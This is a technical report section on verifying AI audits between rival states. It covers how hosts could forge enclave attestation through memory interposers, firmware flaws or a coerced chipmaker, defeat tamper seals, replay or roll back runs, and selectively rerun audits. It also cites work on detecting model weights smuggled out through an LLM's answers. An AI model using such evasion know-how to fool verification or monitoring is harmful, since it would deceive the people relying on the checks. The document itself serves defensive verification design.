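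| Diverted connections, July 2026 | The client doesn't check which machine it has reached | Control over the connection | Not specific to one maker | A valid report from the wrong machine | List the chip's identity in the manifest |

The ten dated cases from 2025 and 2026 became public within twenty months, an average of one every two months. A relying party should therefore expect researchers to publish several new attacks during a one-year agreement, and a state may also know of unpublished ones.

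### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD issued fixes for attacks that needed only software, because they promise protection from the host's software, but declined to fix attacks that needed an interposer. Intel's statement on WireTap and Battering RAM says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Intel did not plan to assign a vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out any mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

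The makers have a reasonable case for leaving out full freshness. They sell these processors mainly to cloud companies, which guard their buildings and would lose customers if technicians were caught with interposers. Full freshness would impose its overhead on every customer, though few need the protection. Chuang and colleagues blame a mismatch between design and use. The makers assume that the operator protects the hardware, while many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator.

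Chipmakers can add physical protection when enough customers want it. AMD has announced a line of chips for uses such as defence systems, each with a second die of sensors bonded to its back to detect tampering. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027, and that AMD warns tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are not server processors, and a shield around the die wouldn't protect data on its way to separate memory modules. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans better attestation for TDX but has given no dates.

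Operators of services that use enclaves have often argued that such attacks work only in a controlled laboratory with expensive equipment. The argument has some force in a commercial data centre, where an intruder must get past guards and an employee risks prison. It has weakened as the price of the equipment has fallen from six figures to \$159. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

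The argument fails between rival states because the host owns both the server and the laboratory, and employs the guards. Only the consequences of being discovered could deter it, and the relying party can't detect the forgery from the report. The hardware's guarantee becomes meaningful again only if the machine is kept where the host can't open it unobserved, such as under joint custody.

Fabricked required no physical access, so a host that kept control of the machine's software could have carried out the attack even with guards around the machine. Joint custody therefore has to cover the motherboard firmware and management software as well as the machine's case.

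### A chip maker under government orders

Trust in an attestation report depends on the chip's maker certifying only keys that belong to genuine chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each hold signing keys that can certify any public key as belonging to a genuine processor or GPU. A government that can secretly compel one of these companies could generate its own key, obtain a certificate for it, and sign any report it wanted, without an interposer or a flaw in the chip. The certificate would be authentic, so the relying party's software, working as designed, would accept it.

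The risk of forgery depends on which country is being inspected. If China is inspected and hosts an American server, the American relying party has little reason to fear that Intel will help Beijing forge a clean verdict. If the United States is inspected, a Chinese relying party has to consider that Intel might help Washington forge one. If the two countries audited each other on the same American hardware, the United States would therefore get better evidence than China. Requiring matching reports from Intel and AMD would protect against a flaw in one company's design, but both companies answer to the US government.

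One response is to let the relying party choose which country the chip comes from. A Chinese relying party could ask for the audit of an American company to run on a Chinese processor hosted by that company. The company would worry about hidden functions that could leak its documents, but it controls the building and can restrict the machine's output to one bit. Matching the speed of an Nvidia GPU would be harder, but a monthly audit can tolerate slow hardware.

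The parties could also record the chip's public key in the manifest when they jointly pick the machine from a large stock. A certificate the maker later issued for another key would then be useless. Recording the key doesn't help if the maker kept a copy of the chip's secret. AMD can issue a certificate for a new firmware version without the chip's involvement, which suggests that it holds enough information to derive the chip's signing key. A government that obtained this information could sign as the chip both sides had picked.

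A chipmaker could instead be compelled to sign malicious firmware. Intel's report includes a hash of the software module that runs TDX, so the manifest can specify one version and the parties can reject any other. AMD's report identifies the security processor's firmware by version numbers that AMD assigns, so malicious firmware could carry an accepted number.

### Revocation and its delays

A chip maker can revoke a certificate when it learns that the key has leaked, and it can fix flawed firmware and mark older versions as outdated. Both remedies depend on somebody telling the maker about the problem. Researchers do this, but a state that had extracted a key to forge audit reports would not. Physical attacks are harder to remedy because every chip of the affected design is vulnerable and the maker has no fixed version to require. Revoking the certificates of all these chips would shut down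 services around the world that depend on attestation, and companies that class the attack as out of scope are unlikely to do so.

The public also learns of flaws months after the makers do, because researchers normally give a company time to prepare a fix. The delay is sensible for most users.

| Case | Reported to a maker | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signatures | September 2024 | February 2025 | About 4 months |
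| TEE.fail | April 2025 (Intel) | October 2025 | 6 months |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |

Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia heard of TEE.fail in June 2025 and AMD in August. With monthly audits, a host that found the Fabricked flaw on the day the researchers reported it could have forged about eight verdicts before the relying party had any public reason to doubt them. The host's government might also have heard of the flaw from the maker during those months, while the rival government had not.

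A rival state that checks reports offline may miss a recent revocation. It should fetch the revocation lists again on the day of each audit, preferably from several places, and keep every version.

A government with influence over the chip maker could also abuse revocation by having a machine's certificate revoked after an honest audit reaches an embarrassing verdict, then declaring the result void. The manifest should therefore state which revocation list applies to a given run and how long afterwards a revocation can reopen it. If a later revocation does cast doubt on a verdict, the old report can't settle the matter. The parties would need the committed documents and the agreed model, both still intact, to rerun the audit on another machine.

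## Keeping the hardware out of either side's sole control

The cheapest forgeries require only a few minutes of unsupervised access to the server. In the worked example, the inspected party owns the server and can get that access at any time. The table lists ways to prevent or expose such access, from weakest to strongest. The last is joint custody, under which neither side can reach the hardware without the other's presence or knowledge.

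| Measure | What the relying party gains | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines at known sites | Reason to think that a third party guards the machine | Small registries and one check for a large cloud, all in commercial use |
| Seals and cameras | A chance of learning later that someone opened the case | Many products, some in use for nuclear safeguards |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Marks of any opening that are harder to hide | Products for small devices |
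| Tamper-responding enclosure | A secret key that disappears when someone breaks in | Products for key storage; designs for AI chips |
| Jointly guarded site | No private access for either side | Designs only, for AI |

### Machines at known sites

An attestation report identifies a chip and its software but not their location. One remedy is to accept reports only from chips in professional data centres, where a stranger can't attach an interposer. The idea predates the recent attacks. Route Fifty (2013) describes a demonstration by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which a cloud customer could check that its job was running in a secure location.

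Several companies that depend on enclaves have formed an alliance for this purpose. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, members visit a data centre, confirm that it has guards and locks, and record each chip's hardware identity and location in a public registry, where several members must sign each entry. zkVerify (2025), a member company, describes a ceremony in which participants sent machines random challenges and checked their Intel TDX reports on the spot. The ceremony covered only a handful of machines, with a sixth due within weeks.

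A cloud company can also vouch for its own machines. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has made its software check whether a machine belongs to Google Cloud. It has also designed a protocol that combines the chip maker's signature with one from the data centre's operator, and Intel has announced a similar endorsement. The user then has to trust the operator. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, criticises Microsoft's attestation service as a black box whose signature users must take on trust.

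Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) mentions a way to roughly estimate the machine's location without an operator. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. This would rule out a laboratory on another continent, but not one nearby.

These checks could work for two companies that rent a machine from a cloud provider neither of them owns. They are much weaker against a state, which can give orders to any cloud company on its territory. They are useless if the inspected party is the cloud company. A registry entry also shows only where the chip was on the day of the visit. If someone had already copied its key, reports signed with the copy would still match the entry.

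### What a seal is worth

If the machine stays with the inspected party, the relying party can seal the case and return to examine the seal before each audit. The seal is meant to be hard to repair or replace, so that an intruder leaves evidence, but it does not keep anyone out.

The best evidence on how well seals work comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) gave early results for 94 seals, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the most detailed figures, for 244 designs ranging from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. Half of them had critical uses, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all 244, removing each seal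 and then putting it back or replacing it without detection.

| To defeat one seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a practised person | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies, first time | \$78 | \$5 |
| Cost of each later attack on the same design | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds, on average, to the time needed to defeat it. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader and overlooked visible damage. *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, from Argonne National Laboratory, where the team later worked, presents the same 244 designs, so it is not independent confirmation.

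The figures are twenty years old and describe seals as people then used them. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for about 60% of the attacks and more complicated ones for another 30%. Most involved better installation and inspection, such as giving the inspector a genuine seal for comparison. Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed in a press release that defeating one seal does not defeat a whole security programme. But the team used only basic tools, and a state could do more. Johnston (2006) warns in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

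Monthly audits leave the host about thirty days between visits. Installing an interposer takes a few minutes, and defeating a typical seal would add less than a minute. Cameras make tampering harder because the host has to defeat them as well. The relying party would have to supply cameras that sign their pictures, and the inspected party would want them to show only the outside of the case.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a further check. Every few seconds, the relying party sends the hardware a cryptographic challenge that only the original key can answer. Technicians normally have to switch a server off to work on its memory modules, so installing an interposer would leave a gap in the replies. The check works only if nobody copied the key before the challenges began.

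According to Johnston, ordinary seals are weak because they have to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. In his team's prototypes, the inspector stored a secret in the seal at installation, and the seal erased it when someone opened the container. An intruder then had no evidence to hide and would have had to guess the secret, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success if it was four bytes long. The inspector had to report the secret to headquarters, which also proved that the inspection had taken place. One electronic version cost less than \$8 in parts.

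### Enclosures that react

An enclosure around the whole server can be tamper-evident or tamper-responding. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if it has been opened, but someone has to look for them. It needs no power, and a false alarm leads only to an investigation. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors and a battery, and it erases its secrets as soon as someone breaks in. A false alarm, perhaps from a jolt or a cold night, can destroy the keys. In a monthly audit, a tamper-evident enclosure might reveal weeks later that a verdict was unreliable, whereas a tamper-responding one could prevent the host from signing a false verdict.

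FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels:

- Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating that shows damage.
- Level 3 requires a strong case and circuits that erase secret keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires a detection layer around the whole module that reacts to penetration from any direction. The module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to cause errors.

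Some commercial key-storage cards meet Level 4. Such a card draws a few tens of watts at most, so its maker can wrap the electronics in a fine conductive mesh, fill the gaps with resin and let the heat escape through the metal case. An eight-GPU server is harder to seal this way because it can draw about 14 kilowatts. If the cooling air warms by 15 degrees, the fans have to move about three quarters of a cubic metre of air through the server every second, and someone could insert a probe through the openings. Liquid cooling replaces the vents with pipes, but the pipes, power cables and network cables still pass through the wall. The cables can also carry information out. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data even when the GPU is in its confidential mode.

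Repairs are also difficult. GPUs fail fairly often, and opening a tamper-responding case to replace one would erase the keys, so both sides would have to attend every repair and set up new keys. The server in the worked example is easier to manage because it has one GPU, might draw about one kilowatt, and needs a single network cable for a job that lasts about an hour a month.

An enclosure added later can't erase the secrets that Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's reports depend on, because those secrets are inside the chips. The two sides could instead place a small key module in the enclosure, list its public key in the manifest, and require its signature on every verdict. A host that broke in and stole the processor's key would lose the module's key. But a host that subverted the server through software, as in the Fabricked attack, could still get a false verdict signed.

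*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around one or more AI chips, their memory and a "guarantee processor". This general-purpose chip, ideally open-source, sits between the AI chips and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction and enforce rules on what the AI chips do. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the AI chips and the guarantee processor lose their secrets, including the key that signs claims. As an option, tampering can also blow microscopic fuses that make the AI chips permanently useless.

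Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. It distinguishes guarantees built into new chips from retrofits to existing ones. A retrofit suits the audit better, because the relying party could trust a small open guarantee processor and the enclosure instead of Nvidia's closed confidential mode. The GPU might still compute wrongly, but the guarantee processor could commit to everything that entered and left the GPU, so that someone could check the work later by repeating it.

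This is still a design, and an enclosure strong enough for rival states would be hard to build. Harack and colleagues think it would be very difficult either to resist or to reveal tampering by a state willing to spend time and money. They nevertheless suggest using enclosures for armed forces that can't disclose where their computers are. Both sides would inspect a data centre in a shipping container and seal it, and its owner could then move it anywhere. If the container stopped answering challenges for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. The sensors could reveal the container's position. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note when each container registered it, so the designers suggest shielding and less precise sensors.

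### A site that both sides guard

The strongest option gives neither side private access to the hardware. Harack and colleagues call their version a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international institution would run it, both sides would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both.

Inspectors would be present throughout construction and installation. They would return to supervise repairs and upgrades, to make random checks, and to carry out any inspection that one side demanded. Cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers would be used between visits to detect anyone touching the equipment. These sensors can detect a person at a rack without revealing what the chips are computing, but detailed power readings would have to stay inside the site.

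In the worked example, the 10,000 documents come to roughly 80 MB of text and would fit on a memory stick. The inspected party could send the encrypted files with one courier and the decryption key with another, with the key itself encrypted so that only the agreed machine could read it. The site would need no network connection, which would prevent most remote attacks. However, Harack and colleagues point out that an isolated site is harder to monitor, because the monitoring equipment also has to send information out. The verdict also needs a safe route out, and one of their suggestions is a flag that both sides can see from outside the building.

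The host country could seize the site, so the designers suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that holds data. Either side could then also stop an audit that was going badly for it, so the agreement would have to say how to treat an interrupted run. Using several sites in different countries would make it harder for one host to threaten a shutdown.

Harack and colleagues say that construction could start immediately, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also say that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. In a summary, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, estimates that a system for verifying computations at large scale may take a few years of intense effort.

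One monthly audit needs far less, perhaps a single server in a locked room. To keep the documents on site, the parties could even put the room in the inspected party's building, with each side supplying a lock and a camera. The relying party would then have to accept that its rival controls the walls, the power supply and the access road. A neutral building would reduce that risk, but the documents would have to travel there. In either place, neither side could change the motherboard firmware or start the machine without the other.

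Joint custody also makes attestation more useful, because Intel and AMD assume a trustworthy operator and a jointly guarded room comes close to providing one. Joint custody does not protect against a chip that its maker altered before delivery.

### Chips that nobody can inspect and then use

Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. An inspector might photograph one layer under a microscope, remove it and photograph the next, but Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this would work for a whole chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one does not show that another is safe.

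Random choice still makes cheating risky. Suppose the parties buy 20 processors of one model from ordinary dealers without saying what they are for. They then draw lots, pick one for the audit, and divide nine others between their laboratories to take apart. If the supplier altered $k$ of the 20, the chance that an altered chip runs the audit while all nine dismantled chips are clean is

$$P = \frac{k}{20} \cdot \binom{20-k}{9} \Big/ \binom{19}{9}.$$

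This is 5% for one altered chip, 5.3% for two, and less for three or more. The calculation assumes that the laboratories would recognise an alteration. If the maker had put the same hidden function in every chip, all 20 would look alike, and finding it would require design files that chip companies guard closely.

Another protection is to put machines from rival suppliers in the same room, such as one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and accept a verdict only if both produce it. Each side then needs to trust only its own supplier's machine, because a false verdict would require both machines to be wrong in the same way. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the devices that hash network traffic, possibly with a third from a neutral supplier. A hidden transmitter in either machine could still leak the documents, so the room would need radio shielding.

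Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its radiation would reveal secrets of its design. An "information barrier" measures the radiation and displays only pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that it contains no hidden switch. Alexander Glaser of Princeton told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the inspection site can make the device show a pass whenever it likes.

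The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to build such a device together. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes its two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, which stood in for weapon material without exposing secrets, and the other measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The second used custom modules built from parts anyone could buy, with a simple 8-bit microcontroller to process the data. The project published the circuit diagrams and software, so either side could study the design, build its own copy and compare it with the one in use.

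Kütt and Glaser conclude that, after thirty years of work, no device has satisfied both sides. An inspector might want to take the device apart after a measurement, but that is when the host has most reason to refuse, because the device has just held secret data. The auditor's server has the same problem, since it will have held all 10,000 documents. Dismantling randomly chosen copies avoids that conflict, but it is useful only if the copies are simple enough to understand.

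Kütt and Glaser's solution is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed its circuits, reconstructed the complete diagram and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that a chip this limited leaves hardly any room for a hidden function. They also consider it implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed.

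They built a prototype from an Apple IIe computer, a standard radiation detector and two circuit boards of their own. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into twelve energy bands, and compares the count $M_i$ in each band with the count $T_i$ from a trusted reference object:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}.$$

If the result exceeds an agreed limit, the object fails. A measurement takes two to three minutes and produces essentially the same spectra as a modern instrument. The tests used small laboratory sources in a mock-up, not real warheads.

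A 6502 is far too slow to run the auditor model. At 10,000 multiplications a second, the $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations in the worked example would take about four million years. But it could run the output filter. The 10,000 answers fit in 1,250 bytes, and an old processor could reduce them to one bit and release it at the agreed time. The inspected party could then be confident that nothing else left through that route. The relying party would gain less, because the answers would still come from a modern machine.

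As a compromise, the model itself could run on servers about ten years old. One server sustaining a trillion operations a second would need about 15 days to read the documents, and 100 would need less than four hours. These servers lack the protected modes of newer ones, but those modes matter less in a guarded room with no other users. Kütt and Glaser's argument about age is weaker here, because a general backdoor in server processors would already have been valuable to an intelligence service ten years ago.

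## Ruling out replays, rollbacks and selective reruns

If both sides guard the machine, nobody has copied its keys, and an attestation report passes all thirteen checks, the relying party knows that the agreed program read the agreed documents and produced the verdict. But the program could also have run the day before and given a different verdict. The hardware signs a report for every run that requests one and does not count them, so a host can collect twenty genuine reports and hand over only one.

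| Method | What the host does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Shows an old report again | March's clean report stands in for April's |
| Rollback | Restarts the enclave from an earlier saved state | A program limited to one run a month loses its record of having run |
| Cloning | Starts several copies of the enclave and gives them different inputs | One copy reads all 10,000 documents and another reads 9,999 |
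| Selective rerun | Repeats the honest job and releases only the best result | Nine runs find a violation, and the host reports the tenth |

The thirteen checks stop the simplest of these attacks. The relying party's fresh challenge exposes a replayed report, and the document root exposes a verdict on only 9,999 of the 10,000 documents. Cloning can also harm the inspected party. If the relying party hosts the machine and the program accepts any subset of the documents, the relying party can find the one incriminating document in 14 runs by repeatedly halving the collection.

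### What hidden runs are worth

If the model misses the one incriminating document one time in ten, as before, the chance of at least one clean verdict grows with the number of hidden runs:

| Hidden runs | Chance of a clean verdict | Time on one GPU at 53 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 53 minutes |
| 10 | 65% | 9 hours |
| 22 | 90% | 19 hours |
| 44 | 99% | 39 hours |

Selective reruns help a host most when there are few violations to hide. If three documents show violations and the model has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it will miss all three in about one run in a thousand. The host would then need about 2,300 runs, or 85 days on one server, for a 90% chance of getting at least one such run.

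An honest party also has a reason to cheat, because three hidden runs would cut its risk of a false "violation" from 63% to 25%. A relying party that discovered hidden runs therefore could not infer from them that the inspected party had committed a violation.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which is roughly true if the model writes out its reasoning and samples its tokens. In the worked example, the manifest fixes the seed at 0 and requires the model to always choose the most probable token. Repeated runs then differ only through rounding errors, so hidden reruns gain little unless a document is close to the threshold.

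### Drawing a seed that neither side can steer

However, a fixed seed makes rehearsal on a private copy of the model more reliable. The inspected party can reword the incriminating memo until it passes and only then commit to the documents. At the speed assumed earlier, the model reads one document in a third of a second. If each rewording had a one-in-ten chance of passing, 22 attempts would take about seven seconds and give a 90% chance that at least one version passes.

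The seed should therefore be generated after the inspected party commits to its documents. The seed must also affect the result, for example by controlling the model's random word choices or by selecting one of several agreed prompts. The inspected party then gets only one draw. It can still look for a wording that fools the model under most seeds, but that is harder, and committing to records when they are created leaves less time to search.

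The inspected party can also steer a seed computed from the document root. Changing one of the secret random numbers in the hash tree changes the root, and therefore the seed, without altering any document. The party can repeat this until it gets a seed it likes, which is known as grinding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measured grinding in a scheme that proves only a random selection of a model's layers. When the selection depended only on the host's commitment, each new attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the host did not have to rerun the model. The scheme avoids this by taking the selection from a random value that appears after the commitment.

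*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to detect hosts that smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. The method assumes trusted random numbers tied to each request, fixed sampling settings, and a limited, auditable number of retries. An audit between rivals has to provide these conditions itself, because a host that could choose the random seeds could hide a message in answers that all looked statistically normal.

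One way is to use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The parties agree in advance which number to use, such as the one published at noon on Friday. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, but a Chinese party could not rule out that the US government knew the numbers beforehand. A group of companies and universities runs another, called drand, in which several members must cooperate to produce each number.

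Two rivals can also make the seed together:

$$s = H(j \,\|\, a \,\|\, b).$$

Here $j$ is the job number. The inspected party commits to a random number $a$ along with its documents, and the relying party then sends its own random number $b$. Neither party knows the other's number when it chooses its own, so neither can steer the result. A beacon is still useful if third countries have to believe the verdict, because the two parties could collude and choose both numbers.

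The inspected party could learn $b$, compute the seed, rehearse the run and pull out if the result was bad. To prevent this, the relying party should encrypt $b$ so that only the enclave can read it.

### One numbered job

The remedies fit together as follows for job number 17.

1. Both sides write the job number and a deadline in the manifest and sign it. They will accept one verdict for job 17.
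2. The inspected party publishes the document root and the hash of $a$.
3. The host starts the enclave, which creates new keys and sends a launch report that contains the relying party's fresh challenge.
4. The relying party checks the report. It then adds an entry to a transparency log with the job number, the document root, and the hashes of the manifest and the enclave's public keys.
5. The relying party encrypts $b$ with that enclave's key and sends it. It never encrypts $b$ for any other key.
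6. The program computes the seed, reads the documents and requests a final report, whose data field now also covers the log entry and the seed.
7. The verdict goes into the log and closes job 17.

The program cannot start reading without $b$, so $b$ acts as a single-use key. A clone has its own keys and cannot open the message. Software alone cannot make the key single-use because, as *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) points out, anyone can copy software and run it again. Secure hardware or an exchange with another party has to limit the number of uses. In the steps above, the relying party does this by sending $b$ only once. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version, in which an enclave needs a lease before it may start.

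In a guarded room without a network, the hardware has to limit how many times the program can run. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) describes a computer that Alice prepares and delivers to Bob, with her secret input encrypted on the disk so that only the agreed program can decrypt it. A flag in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard, records whether the program has already run. Bob adds his own input and gets one result. The relying party could deliver $b$ to the room in the same way, provided that neither side could open the machine alone and tamper with the chip.

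The log entry in step 4 makes an abandoned run visible. If job 17 has a start entry and no verdict by the deadline, both sides can see that someone withheld a result or that something broke. A transparency log keeps its entries in a hash tree and publishes the root after each addition, so anyone who has an earlier root can check that the new tree still contains every old entry. A dishonest operator could still show each side a different log, so the rivals should compare roots regularly or each keep a full copy. The log does not record rehearsals on the inspected party's own computers. Nobody can prevent these, but the late seed makes them less useful.

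### Why an enclave cannot count its own runs

The program can't enforce a single run on its own, because it would have to remember the first run after a restart, and the processor keeps no memory for it. Enclave programs store such records on the host's disk, encrypted and signed with a key that only the same program on the same chip can use. The host can't read or change the file, but it can replace it with an older copy that doesn't record the run.

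*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account with a balance of 300. The attacker empties it by sending 100 to one user and 200 to another, then restarts the enclave with the state saved before the transfers and has 300 to spend again. *Chimera* (2026) describes the same problem, a lack of "state continuity", in current enclaves, including Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. For example, a computer that has voted in a group decision can vote again after a rollback. The missing freshness in server memory is a related weakness, but a rollback needs only access to the disk.

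The usual defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. The program saves the counter's value with its data, and after a restart it rejects data with an older value. Intel once offered such counters for SGX, its older type of enclave, which isolates a single program. Matetic and colleagues found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after 1.05 million writes, a limit that an audit adding one a month would take more than 87,000 years to reach. The more serious weakness for rivals is that the host can delete every counter by reinstalling Intel's support software or removing the motherboard's battery.

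Counters also don't stop cloning by themselves. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 programs designed for SGX and found 14 that an attacker could exploit with clones, including 3 that used counters to prevent rollback. SGX doesn't limit how many copies of an enclave a host can start on one machine, and all the copies can open the same saved files. Their tool, CloneBuster, accurately detects copies by the traces they leave in the processor's shared cache, but it can't detect a copy on another server.

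A program can block clones by checking a counter at startup and increasing it before accepting any request. The service in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) does this, and starts only if the counter matches the version number of its database. Once the counter has increased, a second copy finds a mismatch and exits. The two numbers match again after an orderly shutdown but not after a crash, so a crash could lock out an honest operator.

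### Memoir, ROTE and Nimble

Several systems solve the lockout problem or move the counter out of the host's reach. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), they share a basic design. The program hashes all its data into one value, combines it with a counter and signs the result, so it can later recognise stale data.

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, replace the counter with a summary of everything the program has been asked to do:

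$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n).$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$-th request. The latest summary stays in the TPM's protected memory. After a crash the host may repeat the last request, but the program checks that the request and the saved state produce the stored summary. The program is deterministic and draws its random numbers from a protected seed, so repeating the request gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. Memoir assumes that the attacker can restart the machine and control its disk but cannot carry out sophisticated attacks on the hardware.

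Memoir adds about 76 milliseconds to a request, 43 to save the request to disk and 33 to write to the TPM. A faster version saves 17 milliseconds but needs a backup power supply. A machine-checked proof of 5,816 steps supports the method. Memoir would suit a jointly guarded server, where the assumption about hardware attacks is reasonable.

ROTE relies on other computers instead of a chip in the same one. Whenever an enclave changes its state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on other machines, and after a restart it asks them for the latest value. The group needs

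$$n = f + 2u + 1$$

machines to tolerate $f$ that an attacker controls and $u$ that don't answer. If every update and every query must reach $f + u + 1$ machines, any two such sets share at least $f + 1$, so at least one honest machine in both knows the latest value. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. The remaining attack is to reset the whole group to its initial state.

For rivals, $f$ has to cover all the machines that one side owns. If each side contributes two machines, and either side could switch its two off, then $f$ and $u$ are both 2 and the group needs seven machines, three of them owned by neutral parties.

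Nimble, which Microsoft Research and several universities presented in 2023, keeps an append-only ledger in ordinary cloud storage. A small group of enclaves keeps only the hash of the latest entry in memory, and a majority of them must sign each addition. Nimble relies on the hardware to protect these enclaves, whereas ROTE allows for some compromised machines. Reported delays were about 3 milliseconds with storage in memory and 30 with a commercial storage service. Because an enclave loses its memory when its machine stops, Nimble also includes a way to replace enclaves safely. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a design for replicated storage that can recover even if every copy is rolled back, provided that this does not happen too often.

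All these delays are negligible for a monthly job. In a two-party audit, the relying party's computer is outside the host's control, so its log entry for job 17 can replace the counter. A neutral group is useful when the two sides keep conflicting logs, or when the relying party might claim to have lost its copy.

### Claimed crashes and missing verdicts

A host can also wait for a bad verdict, cut the power and report a hardware fault. The enclave can't help establish whether the fault was real, because a program that restarts can't distinguish an attack from a genuine crash (*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, 2017).

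The host can make a selective claim only if it learns the verdict before the relying party does. Parno and colleagues warn that timing alone can reveal a result. If the audit program read the documents in order and stopped at the first violation, the host could infer from a run of 22 minutes instead of 53 that document 4,217 had been flagged. The program should therefore read every document, so that the fixed release time in the manifest hides how long the run took. It should also encrypt the verdict for the relying party and make both possible messages the same length. The report's data field needs a secret random number, because the host could otherwise compute the hashes for "clean" and "violation" and see which matches. Once the relying party confirms receipt, the program can give the inspected party the key, so that party can check that only one bit left the machine.

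Even without seeing the verdict, a guilty party expects to fail nine times in ten, so it would send nothing every month if a missing verdict had lighter consequences than a "violation". The agreement therefore has to treat a missing verdict as a failed inspection, with equally serious consequences.

This rule can fail honest parties. If an honest server has a 1% chance of failing during a monthly audit, its owner has an 11% chance of at least one failed inspection a year. One retry on a spare server cuts that to about 0.1%, if the faults are independent. As in Memoir, the retry must use the same job number, documents and seed, so that the relying party can log the replacement and then encrypt the same $b$ for the new enclave. This is the one exception to step 5.

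Rerunning the auditor doesn't help a guilty host if every run produces the same verdict. If runs vary independently and the host can see each verdict before choosing which to report, a 10% chance of a clean verdict per run rises to 19% with one retry and 27% with two. If the host can't see the verdicts, its chance stays at 10% because it can't pick the better run.

The parties can also limit how often one side may claim a crash. At a fault rate of 1% a month, an honest party would have three or more failures in a year only about once in 5,000 years, so a third claim within a year could trigger a visit by inspectors. A claimed crash should only postpone the audit, since a party that could cancel audits would save its claims for the months when it had something to hide.

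The relying party can abuse the rule too, by blocking the network or denying that the verdict arrived. Sending the encrypted verdict to several logs, at least one of them run by a neutral party, protects against that. At a jointly guarded site, where either side might be able to wipe the machine, the failure should count against whichever side wiped it. If the cameras can't show who interrupted the run, both sides can repeat it on the spare server with the same documents and seed.

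## Getting two runs of the same model to agree

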